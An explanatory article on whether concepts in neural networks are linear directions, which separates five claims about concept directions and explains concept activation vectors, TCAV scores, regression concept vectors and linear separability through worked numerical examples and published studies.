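# Are concepts in neural networks straight lines from less to more?

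## What it means for a concept to be a direction

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing several long lists of numbers. The weights it uses to compute them are set by training rather than chosen by a person, and people can learn almost nothing from reading the lists. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers represent. Much of this research assumes that a concept people can name, such as "striped", "old" or "honest", corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these numbers, and that moving along that direction means moving from less of the concept to more.

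The statement that a concept is a direction combines at least five claims, and some can be true of a network when others are false. Distinguishing them requires a little vocabulary and geometry.

### Layers, activations and projections

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and outputs a new list. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the last block of layers in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, outputs about 100,000 numbers (7 × 7 × 2048). A language model computes one list per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

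Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. A list of 100,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 100,000 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but lengths and angles work there just as they do on paper. At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers for each input or token, and each list is a point in that layer's activation space (sometimes called "latent space").

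A vector is a list of numbers, pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For the activation (3, 1) and the vector (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Because (0.6, 0.8) has length one, 2.6 is the distance the activation reaches along that direction from the origin. This distance is called the activation's projection on the direction.

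A projection discards much of the information in an activation. The activation (2.2, 1.6) also has the projection 2.6, because it differs from (3, 1) only by a step at right angles to the direction. The points that share a projection form a line in two dimensions, and a 99,999-dimensional space in 100,000 dimensions.

### Probes, centroids and steering

A concept direction is a vector in activation space that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. Most methods for getting one begin with labelled examples.

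One way to find a concept's direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the concept from activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the tool its name. Its probe takes the activations h of one layer and computes softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, this is equivalent to taking a dot product and comparing it with a threshold. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained, and Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

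A linear probe tests only whether information is in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, so it can fail even when the information is present. In ResNet-50, probes trained to name the object in a picture had an error rate of 99 percent on the raw pixels, 94 percent after the first block and 31 percent after the last. The deeper layers can't have added information about the picture, because each layer receives only what the previous one passed on. They converted information already in the pixels into a form that the probe could use.

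Another way to find a direction is to average activations, which doesn't require a classifier. The centroid of a value is the mean activation of all inputs that share that value, such as all photographs of forty-year-olds. Subtracting the mean activation of inputs without a concept from the mean activation of inputs with it gives a direction called the difference-of-means vector.

Steering means changing the activations while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. Usually the researcher adds a multiple of the concept direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the size of the change.

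### From word analogies to a named hypothesis

The idea became popular through word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that some relations between words correspond to nearly constant offsets between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". The change from male to female looked like a single vector that researchers could add to different words.

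The analogy result was real but weaker than the slogan suggests. Linzen (2016) returned to the same analogy problems in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* and found that the arithmetic on its own almost never works. In 93 percent of cases, the word nearest to the computed point was the third word of the question, as if "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out as "woman". The method succeeds only when researchers exclude the question's own words from the possible answers, as they normally do. Even then, part of the success did not depend on the offset. For plurals, ignoring the first pair of words and returning the nearest neighbour of the third gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right answer 45 percent of the time. The full method beat these baselines in every category, so there was some consistent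 offset, but the margin was far smaller in some categories than in others.

Image classifiers came next, when *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary between activations with a concept and activations without it, and the concept activation vector is the normal to that boundary (the arrow perpendicular to it).

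*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) later called this idea the "linear representation hypothesis" and wrote it as a formula. Suppose a network represents features 1, 2 and so on, each with its own direction W₁, W₂ and so on, and an input contains them in amounts x₁, x₂ and so on. The activation is then the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The features may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, such as recognising a dog in a grid of pixels. Only the last step, from the amounts to the activation, has to be linear. Taken literally, the formula requires the activation to move in an exactly straight line when x₁ increases and everything else stays the same.

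*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 papers that used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. It also found an isolated use from 1976, in cognitive science. There the phrase referred to the idea that people arrange numerical samples along an imaginary number line, which is closer to "from less to more" than many modern uses are.

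### Some concepts or all of them

Smith (2024) pointed out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the usual wording of the hypothesis doesn't specify how many of a network's features it covers, and distinguished two forms. The weak form is that neural networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. A long list of concepts with directions does not establish the strong form, because researchers compile such lists by looking for directions.

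Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Hardly any evidence could count against the weak form, which claims only that some concepts are directions. If a concept turns out to have no direction, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some".

Smith also separated the hypothesis from an assumption often made alongside it, that every direction a network uses has a meaning people can understand. This assumption may be false, because a network could use a direction to represent a running count for some internal procedure, and that direction would match nothing in the input or the output.

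### Five claims about one concept

The strong and weak versions of the hypothesis differ over how many concepts have directions. They leave open what it means for one concept to have a direction, and the literature is much less consistent on that question. The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true, but soon switched to asking what it meant after finding at least three distinct ideas under the one name. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) likewise calls it a family of claims. For concepts that come in amounts, such as age, size or curliness, it helps to separate five claims.

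*Readability* is the claim that a linear function of the activations can detect whether the concept is present. A successful linear probe is direct evidence for this claim.

*Order* is the claim that the projection on the concept direction rises with the amount of the concept. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes the whole hypothesis this way, with a projection "monotonically related" to the presence of a property. "Monotonically" means that the projection never falls as the amount grows, though it may rise in uneven steps.

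*Straightness* is the claim that activations for intermediate amounts of a concept lie on the line between the activations for the smallest and largest amounts. The weighted sum of Elhage and colleagues implies this if the amount in their formula is also the amount people would measure.

*Effect* is the claim that adding more of the vector makes the model's output show more of the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the usual inference that if a single direction encodes a feature, adding or subtracting that direction should give some control over what the model generates. Testing this requires measuring the model's output. Adding αv to an activation and then taking the dot product with the same v is not a test, because the score rises by α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v, for any vector v, including a random one.

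*Constancy* is the claim that the same direction works for other inputs, contexts and layers. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) looked for the step from two to three in 46 image models, using handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, a direction did better than chance in every case. When a direction found in one kind of image was applied to another, it did better than chance in 46.9 percent of cases.

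These claims concern different kinds of mathematical object. Readability is about a probe's weights and effect is about a displacement, and Yao and colleagues show that the two behave differently when the units change. For example, a displacement of (1, 1) and a probe with weights (1, 1) point the same way. If we double the first number in every activation and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the displacement becomes (2, 1), and the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings, so the two are now 37 degrees apart. Code stores both as plain lists of the same length, which makes it easy to use one in place of the other.

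### Five amounts on a quarter circle

A small example with made-up activations shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and a concept comes in five amounts, from none to full. The activations for the five amounts sit on a quarter circle of radius one, at 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, so the lowest amount is at (1, 0) and the highest at (0, 1). The vector from the lowest to the highest is (−1, 1), or (−0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. This is the natural candidate for the concept direction, and a difference of means between the two extremes would give the same direction.

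| Amount | Angle | Activation | Projection on the end-to-end direction | Evenly spaced point on the straight line | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) | −0.71 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 22.5° | (0.92, 0.38) | −0.38 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.22 |
| 2 | 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.29 |
| 3 | 67.5° | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.38 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.22 |
| 4 | 90° | (0, 1) | 0.71 | (0, 1) | 0 |

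Order holds because the projections rise at every step from −0.71 to 0.71. The steps are slightly uneven (about 0.32 at the ends and 0.38 in the middle), but order does not require even steps. Readability also holds, because a threshold between any two neighbouring projections separates the lower amounts from the higher ones.

Straightness fails here because the activation for the middle amount is (0.71, 0.71), which is 0.29 away from the middle of the straight line at (0.5, 0.5). No input in the example produces an activation at (0.5, 0.5). The bend does allow a linear probe to pick out the middle amount alone. A probe that uses the direction (0.71, 0.71) gets the values 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92 and 0.71 for the five amounts, so a threshold at 0.96 separates the middle amount from the rest. No linear probe could do this if the five points were in order on a straight line, because a projection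 can only rise, fall or stay the same along a line. Order can also fail while straightness holds, as it would if all five points were on the line but the second and fourth were swapped.

The five points don't show how changing the activation would affect the output. Suppose we start at the lowest amount and add half of the end-to-end vector, which takes us to (0.5, 0.5). If the later layers respond only to the activation's angle, which is now 45 degrees, the output shows the middle amount, as intended. If they respond properly only to activations about one unit from the origin, the output may be garbled, because this one is at 0.71. If their weights ignore these two numbers, the output doesn't change. Every probe and projection gives the same result in all three cases.

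Testing whether a concept's direction is constant requires a second kind of input. Suppose the quarter circle came from photographs, and the same five amounts of the concept in drawings lie on the next quarter, from 90 to 180 degrees. The drawings' projections on the photographs' direction are 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92 and 0.71. They rise and then fall, and a drawing with none of the concept gets the same score as one with the full amount. The direction that works for drawings is at right angles to the one for photographs.

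### What a testable version has to state

Lee and colleagues conclude from this sort of confusion that the truth of the linear representation hypothesis is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They review cases where changing one of these changes the answer.

Whether a concept appears to be a direction depends on how researchers define the feature, which dataset they use, and which layer they examine. The clearest example of the first is a small language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, which has to keep track of the board. Linear probes told the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy, but were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones on the same board. The lower scores alone would have suggested a nonlinear representation. Results also vary by dataset. GloVe, a set of word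 vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75 percent on analogy tests but fell below 30 percent on a larger and more varied benchmark. The mathematical arguments for linear structure mostly cover the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions around the middle (layer 15 of 28 in one broad study of traits such as sycophancy and refusal).

They also complain that papers fail to separate the question of whether a representation forms from the question of whether the model uses it. A probe can answer only the first question, which concerns the path from the input to the activations. The second concerns the path from the activations to the output, and a layer can contain information that has no effect on the output.

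The definition they propose has a part for each. Fix a model M, a location l inside it (a layer, and where relevant a token position), and a distribution D of inputs. Then specify the feature: a correct value y(x) for every input x, a loss function ℓ that scores how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance ε for how much average error is acceptable. Write emb(x) for the activation of input x at that location. The network linearly represents the feature there if some matrix W and offset b exist such that

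$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

This means that the best linear probe of the activations has an average loss, over the stated inputs, no larger than the stated tolerance ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy, so with ε = 0.05 the best probe must be right at least 95 percent of the time.

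The part about use applies only if the first part holds. The researcher specifies an intervention I, a rule for changing the activation emb(x), such as adding a multiple of a concept direction. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(x) with I(emb(x)) changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

This is a clear improvement on the slogan, mostly because a claim in this form can turn out false. But the researcher still has to choose ε and the intervention. Almost any feature will pass if ε is large enough, and whether a feature counts as used depends on the intervention.

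Of the five claims, the part of the definition about formation covers readability. It also nearly covers order if the label is a measured amount instead of a yes or no and ε is small enough. The part about use covers effect, and repeating the test with another D or another l checks constancy. The definition doesn't require straightness. If we number the five amounts on the quarter circle from 0 to 4, a linear regression on their activations recovers every number to within 0.07. The feature therefore passes the test for formation with a very small tolerance, even though the activation for the middle amount is 0.29 away from the straight line between the first and last.

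## How concept activation vectors are computed and used

Kim and colleagues developed the concept activation vector (CAV) to test whether a concept contributes to a network's decision, such as whether stripes contribute when an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra". They wanted people with little knowledge of machine learning to be able to test any concept they could illustrate with pictures, without retraining the network. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), finds a vector for "striped" and measures how the network's score for "zebra" changes with a very small step along that vector.

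### From example pictures to a vector

The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random pictures. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's labels. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. In an image network, these usually form a grid with many numbers at each position, and Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one long list per picture. The user trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets' lists apart. The classifier's weights form a vector perpendicular to its flat boundary, or hyperplane. The CAV is this vector, scaled to length one and pointing to the striped side.

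The classifier's accuracy on pictures outside its training set shows whether it has learned to recognise the concept. In the networks Kim and colleagues studied, classifiers detected colours accurately at every layer, while accuracy for people and objects rose towards the later layers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) reported in *Explaining Explainability* that accuracy is usually 80 to 95 percent, and they kept only vectors whose classifiers reached at least 90 percent. Accuracy will be low if no hyperplane separates examples of the concept from other examples.

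Users can choose the classifier, and some take the difference of means instead. These methods are more alike than they look. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them for equal numbers of concept and random examples. FastCAV, a recent method, takes the vector from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the concept examples, which is exactly half the difference-of-means vector. Ridge regression penalises large weights, and as the penalty grows, its vector approaches the same direction as the other two. With a weaker penalty, a classifier's vector can point in a different direction.

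### From the vector to a score

An image classifier computes one logit for each class, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. Write f_l(x) for the activation of input x at layer l, and h_{l,k}(a) for the logit of class k that the later layers compute from an activation a. The conceptual sensitivity of class k to concept C at input x is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

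The middle expression is a directional derivative. We take a step of length ε along the CAV, divide the change in the logit by ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. The expression on the right gives the same number with less work. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises with each number in the activation, and its dot product with the CAV is the rate of change along the CAV.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs with positive sensitivity. If X_k is the set of inputs from class k, then

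$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the later layers compute the zebra logit as a₁ + 4a₂ − a₂². The gradient is then (1, 4 − 2a₂), and five zebra pictures might give these results:

| Picture | Activation | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
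|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (1, 3) | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 | yes |
| 3 | (3, 1.5) | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | yes |
| 5 | (1, 3) | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 | no |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra picture, and a score near 0 usually means it lowers the logit for almost all of them. A score around 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence on the logit.

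The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If the four positive sensitivities were 0.001, the score would still be 0.8, although the stripes would hardly affect the logit. The score also needs some nonlinearity after the chosen layer. Without any, the gradient is the same for every picture, so all the sensitivities are equal and a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out layers with no nonlinearity after them for this reason.

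### Repeated runs and the comparison with chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random sets, whose CAV has no meaning. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. Each run gives a TCAV score. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter between runs would explain. If it doesn't, they discard the concept for that class and layer. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, for example, they discarded "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

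A concept can pass the test without mattering much. Suppose the scores from 500 runs have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the mean is then about 0.0045, so the mean is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and the concept passes easily, even though it raises the logit for only 52% of the pictures on average.

Later users have changed the details. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs made from pairs of random sets, because the scores of random vectors don't always average exactly 0.5. They vary only the random pictures, so their test can't show whether another collection of striped pictures would give the same result. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) addresses this by also drawing new concept pictures in each of its 20 runs.

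Adding more random pictures makes the CAV more stable, but not always the TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. They attribute this mostly to pictures with a sensitivity close to zero, where a tiny change in the CAV flips the sign. A user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting the random pictures over many runs and averaging the scores.

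Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with that advice because splitting the pictures makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. They train one CAV on all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, Φ(S/τ), where S is the sensitivity, τ is the standard deviation in S that comes from training the CAV on a limited sample, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation above zero counts as 0.84. In their mathematical model, a softer variant has the same average as the score from repeated runs and about a third less variance. Both proposals make the score more repeatable, but the CAV can still represent something other than the intended concept.

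### Comparing related concepts

A CAV separates pictures of a concept from a second set of pictures, so changing the second set changes what the vector means. Kim and colleagues use this to compare related concepts with relative CAVs, which replace the random pictures in the second set with pictures of a related concept. For example, the classifier can learn to separate striped pictures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. The projection on the resulting vector then measures whether a picture is more like stripes or more like dots and meshes, and anything common to all three textures tends not to affect it. Many of the scores in the original experiments come from relative CAVs.

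The term "relative CAV" has since been used in a second sense. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* reports relative CAVs for polyps and for surgical instruments. For "polyp", the researchers put instruments in both the positive and the negative pictures, so that the classifier could not use instruments to tell the two sets apart. This removes a second concept from the comparison, whereas a relative CAV in the original sense compares two concepts with each other.

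### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first checked whether the vectors matched their labels. They sorted pictures by cosine similarity to a CAV, which is the projection on the CAV divided by the length of the activation. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" CAV all showed women wearing neckties. This is the closest the original work comes to testing order, but it falls well short because it shows only the extremes of each ranking, and nobody had measured how strongly each striped picture represents the concept "CEO". The sorting is more useful for exposing associations in the example pictures.

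They then computed scores for GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. As expected, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had a label for gender. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts tested. This is consistent with earlier work, in which pictures generated to activate a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the weight.

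None of these results could be checked against a known right answer, so Kim and colleagues built a test case with one. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the data the caption always named the object, and in others a random word replaced the caption with a fixed probability. They trained four networks, each on data with a different probability. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions indicated roughly how much it relied on the picture.

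For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. These results are the best evidence in the original work that the score reflects what a network uses. They cover four networks, two classes and one pair of concepts, which are about as easy to separate as concepts can be.

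Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps for these networks, which mark the pixels that matter most to a decision. Participants correctly judged from the maps whether the picture or the caption was more important in 52 percent of cases, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They saw only saliency maps, so the experiment shows a weakness of the maps but doesn't measure how well people understand TCAV scores.

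The last experiment used a medical model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 4 in photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose that grade and low for an irrelevant sign. For grade 1, the score for aneurysms was fairly high, although aneurysms indicate a more severe grade. This fits the model's errors, since it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The grade 1 result is more convincing than the grade 4 result because it was unexpected and matched a known error.

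### A perfect score on a curved path

TCAV gives evidence about two of the five claims about concept directions, readability (through the classifier's accuracy) and effect (through the sensitivities). It neither assumes nor tests the other three because of its labels and step size.

The labels record only whether the concept is present. A picture with faint stripes and one with bold stripes are both labeled "striped", so training doesn't require the bolder one to have a larger projection. The projection may still rise with the amount of the concept, but a researcher would have to measure the amounts to find out.

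A high TCAV score implies little about whether a concept is straight. In the invented example, the activations for the five amounts lie on a quarter circle. A classifier trained on the lowest amount, at (1, 0), and the highest, at (0, 1), gives the end-to-end vector (−0.71, 0.71). Suppose the later layers compute a logit equal to the activation's angle in radians. The angle rises fastest along the circle, so the logit's sensitivities to this vector at the five amounts are 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92 and 0.71. All are positive, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible.

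The derivative describes only how the logit changes very close to each activation. In the zebra example, picture 4 has a sensitivity of 0.6 at the activation (2, 2), where the logit is 6. A step of length one along the CAV, to (2.6, 2.8), lowers the logit slightly, to 5.96. A step of length two lowers it to 4.64. The sensitivity is correct, but it gives the wrong sign for any step of about length one or more. For this reason, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) replaces the derivative with a finite step along the CAV. The result then depends on the step length, which the user has to choose.

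### Fitting amounts with regression

Doctors often work with measurements, such as the size of a cell nucleus, that can't sensibly be treated as present or absent. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the classifier with a regression. Each example picture x_j has a measured amount c_j, and the regression concept vector (RCV) is the vector v that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the projections v · f_l(x_j) and the measured amounts. The predicted amount rises fastest in the direction of v.

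The sensitivities are directional derivatives as before, here of the predicted probability of a tumour. Graziani and colleagues combine them into a score that also takes account of their size:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

R² is the share of the variation in the measured amounts that the regression explains, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. The five sensitivities in the zebra example have a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 1.38. If they had come from a regression with an R² of 0.5, Br would be 0.5 × 1.24 / 1.38, or about 0.45. Br is positive if larger amounts tend to raise the output and negative if they tend to lower it. It shrinks towards zero when the regression fits badly or the sensitivities vary widely relative to their mean.

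Their experiment used a ResNet-101, an image classifier that they had trained further to tell tumour from healthy tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. It was right 92 percent of the time. To measure the concepts, they computed six averages for each of 300 images of breast tissue in which the outlines of the nuclei were known. The table gives each measure's ordinary correlation with the network's prediction and the p-values from t-tests over 30 repetitions. A small p-value means the score is unlikely to come from a random direction, and the threshold was 0.01.

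| Measure of the nuclei | Correlation with the prediction | p-value, TCAV | p-value, Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (differences in brightness between nearby pixels) | 0.41 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area | 0.28 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Euler coefficient (connected pieces minus holes) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Eccentricity (how elongated they are) | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Angular second moment (uniformity of texture) | −0.19 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
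| Texture correlation (how well a pixel predicts its neighbour) | −0.30 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast pushed the network towards "tumour". This agrees with the grading system pathologists use, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign. Texture correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it pushed the network towards "healthy".

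Graziani and colleagues divide all the Br scores by the largest absolute value among them, so the strongest concept in any set gets 1 or −1, however weak it is. The −1 therefore doesn't show that the concept is strong in absolute terms. Texture correlation did have four times the Br of contrast, but the ordinary correlations rank the two the other way round, and the two concepts' TCAV scores differ much less, at 0.4 and 0.25 away from neutral. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on the formula.

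The Euler coefficient shows why it helps to include R² in Br. The R² of its regression varied widely between runs and averaged almost zero, so the vectors were probably close to random directions. The TCAV score was still exactly at the significance threshold, because it doesn't account for how well the vector fits. Multiplying by R² reduced Br to about zero, with a p-value of 1.

A regression comes closer than a classifier to testing order because it uses intermediate amounts, but only if its fit holds for new images. A layer often has many more numbers than there are example images, and least squares can then fit almost any list of amounts perfectly, including random ones. In that case, a high R² on the images used for the fit isn't evidence of order. Even a high R² on new images doesn't establish that the concept follows a straight line, as the regression on the quarter circle showed.

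### Concept activation vectors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work uses CAVs to audit medical models, and the method has changed little. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* uses the weights of a logistic regression as its CAV, applies it to three kinds of image classifier, and reports how far the mean TCAV score is from that of random sets. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, shows users how to run the method on their own networks. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), the method is still mostly a research tool in pathology.

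These audits often look for shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer model's reliance on a ruler in the photograph. A shortcut feature is by definition correlated with the diagnosis, and that correlation can mislead the audit. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer model on images without a simulated microscope lens, then audited it with images in which the lens appeared increasingly often alongside melanoma. The model could not have learned to rely on the lens, so the lens's importance should have been zero, yet two CAV-based scores stayed high. A plausible reason is that a classifier trained on such images learns a vector for "lens" that points partly towards melanoma. The melanoma logit then rises along that vector even if the model ignores lenses.

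Regression vectors did better in a different test, on models that take both images and text, reported in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a separate model score how well each image matches a word, fitted a penalised regression to those scores, and averaged the sensitivities without reducing them to signs. Because this needs no human labels, they could test tens of thousands of words.

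To check the method, researchers trained models on simple drawings and compared the models' sensitivity to each concept with the change in output when they changed the drawing itself. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of eight pairs of features, such as square and circle. The method failed for the other two pairs, which concerned position in the image. The researchers also reversed the correlation between a feature and the label after training. The sensitivities still had the right sign for that feature in 92 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for a method that used only correlations between images and outputs. These tests are firmer evidence than the caption test because they compare the score with a measured effect many times. However, a correlation of 0.53 leaves most of the variation in the effects unexplained, and the derivative still measures only the effect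 of small changes.

Researchers have also used the method on models that don't process images. *TPCAV* applies it to models of DNA, using sequences that contain a known motif as the concept examples. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies it to systems that grade spoken language, using the gradient of the predicted grade instead of the gradient of a class logit, as in the original method.

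Some projects use the vectors to change a network. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, add a term to the training objective that pulls a network's activations towards the space spanned by chosen concept vectors. To compute regression vectors, they paste patches of diseased tissue onto healthy images and use the share of pixels covered as the amount of the concept. The method made models more robust to misleading patterns on a set of artificial shapes and in detecting diabetic retinopathy. On the shapes, it worked best when they computed the vectors once at the start, because frequent updates made training unstable.

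The same procedure also produces steering vectors for language models. One of the methods in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) fits a logistic classifier to activations with and without a concept and uses its weights as the steering direction, which is effectively a CAV. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also gets its steering vectors from probes trained on labelled prompts. Steering relies more heavily on the vector than TCAV does, because it moves the activation a finite distance, possibly to a point that no input would produce. TCAV uses only the slope of the output at activations that real inputs produce.

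## Whether a flat boundary separates a concept's presence from its absence

Every concept activation vector is derived from a flat boundary, so the method works only if such a boundary can separate the concept's presence from its absence. Training doesn't guarantee this. An image classifier is trained to separate zebras from cows, but not to separate striped animals from plain ones.

### Four points that no line can separate

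Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and a concept is present at two opposite corners of a square, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent at the other two, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b from the activation (a₁, a₂) and predicts "present" if the result is positive. The results for the two points with the concept add up to 2b, and so do the results for the two points without it. To classify all four points correctly, b would have to be positive for the first pair and not positive for the second, which is impossible, so a line can get at most three right. The difference-of-means vector is zero, because both means are (0, 0), so it gives no direction for separating the points.

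*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how an image classifier could have activations that no flat boundary separates by concept. Suppose the activations for tigers and zebras lie at opposite corners of a square, and those for lions and cows lie at the other two corners. A line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the classifier can recognise all four animals, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

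If the next layer adds a third number, the product a₁a₂, the points with the concept become (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the points without it become (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). A horizontal plane at height zero now separates the two groups. One ordinary layer can compute this product for these four points, because it equals max(0, a₁ + a₂) + max(0, −a₁ − a₂) − 1. A flat boundary can therefore perfectly separate a concept's presence from its absence at one layer even when no flat boundary could at the layer before.

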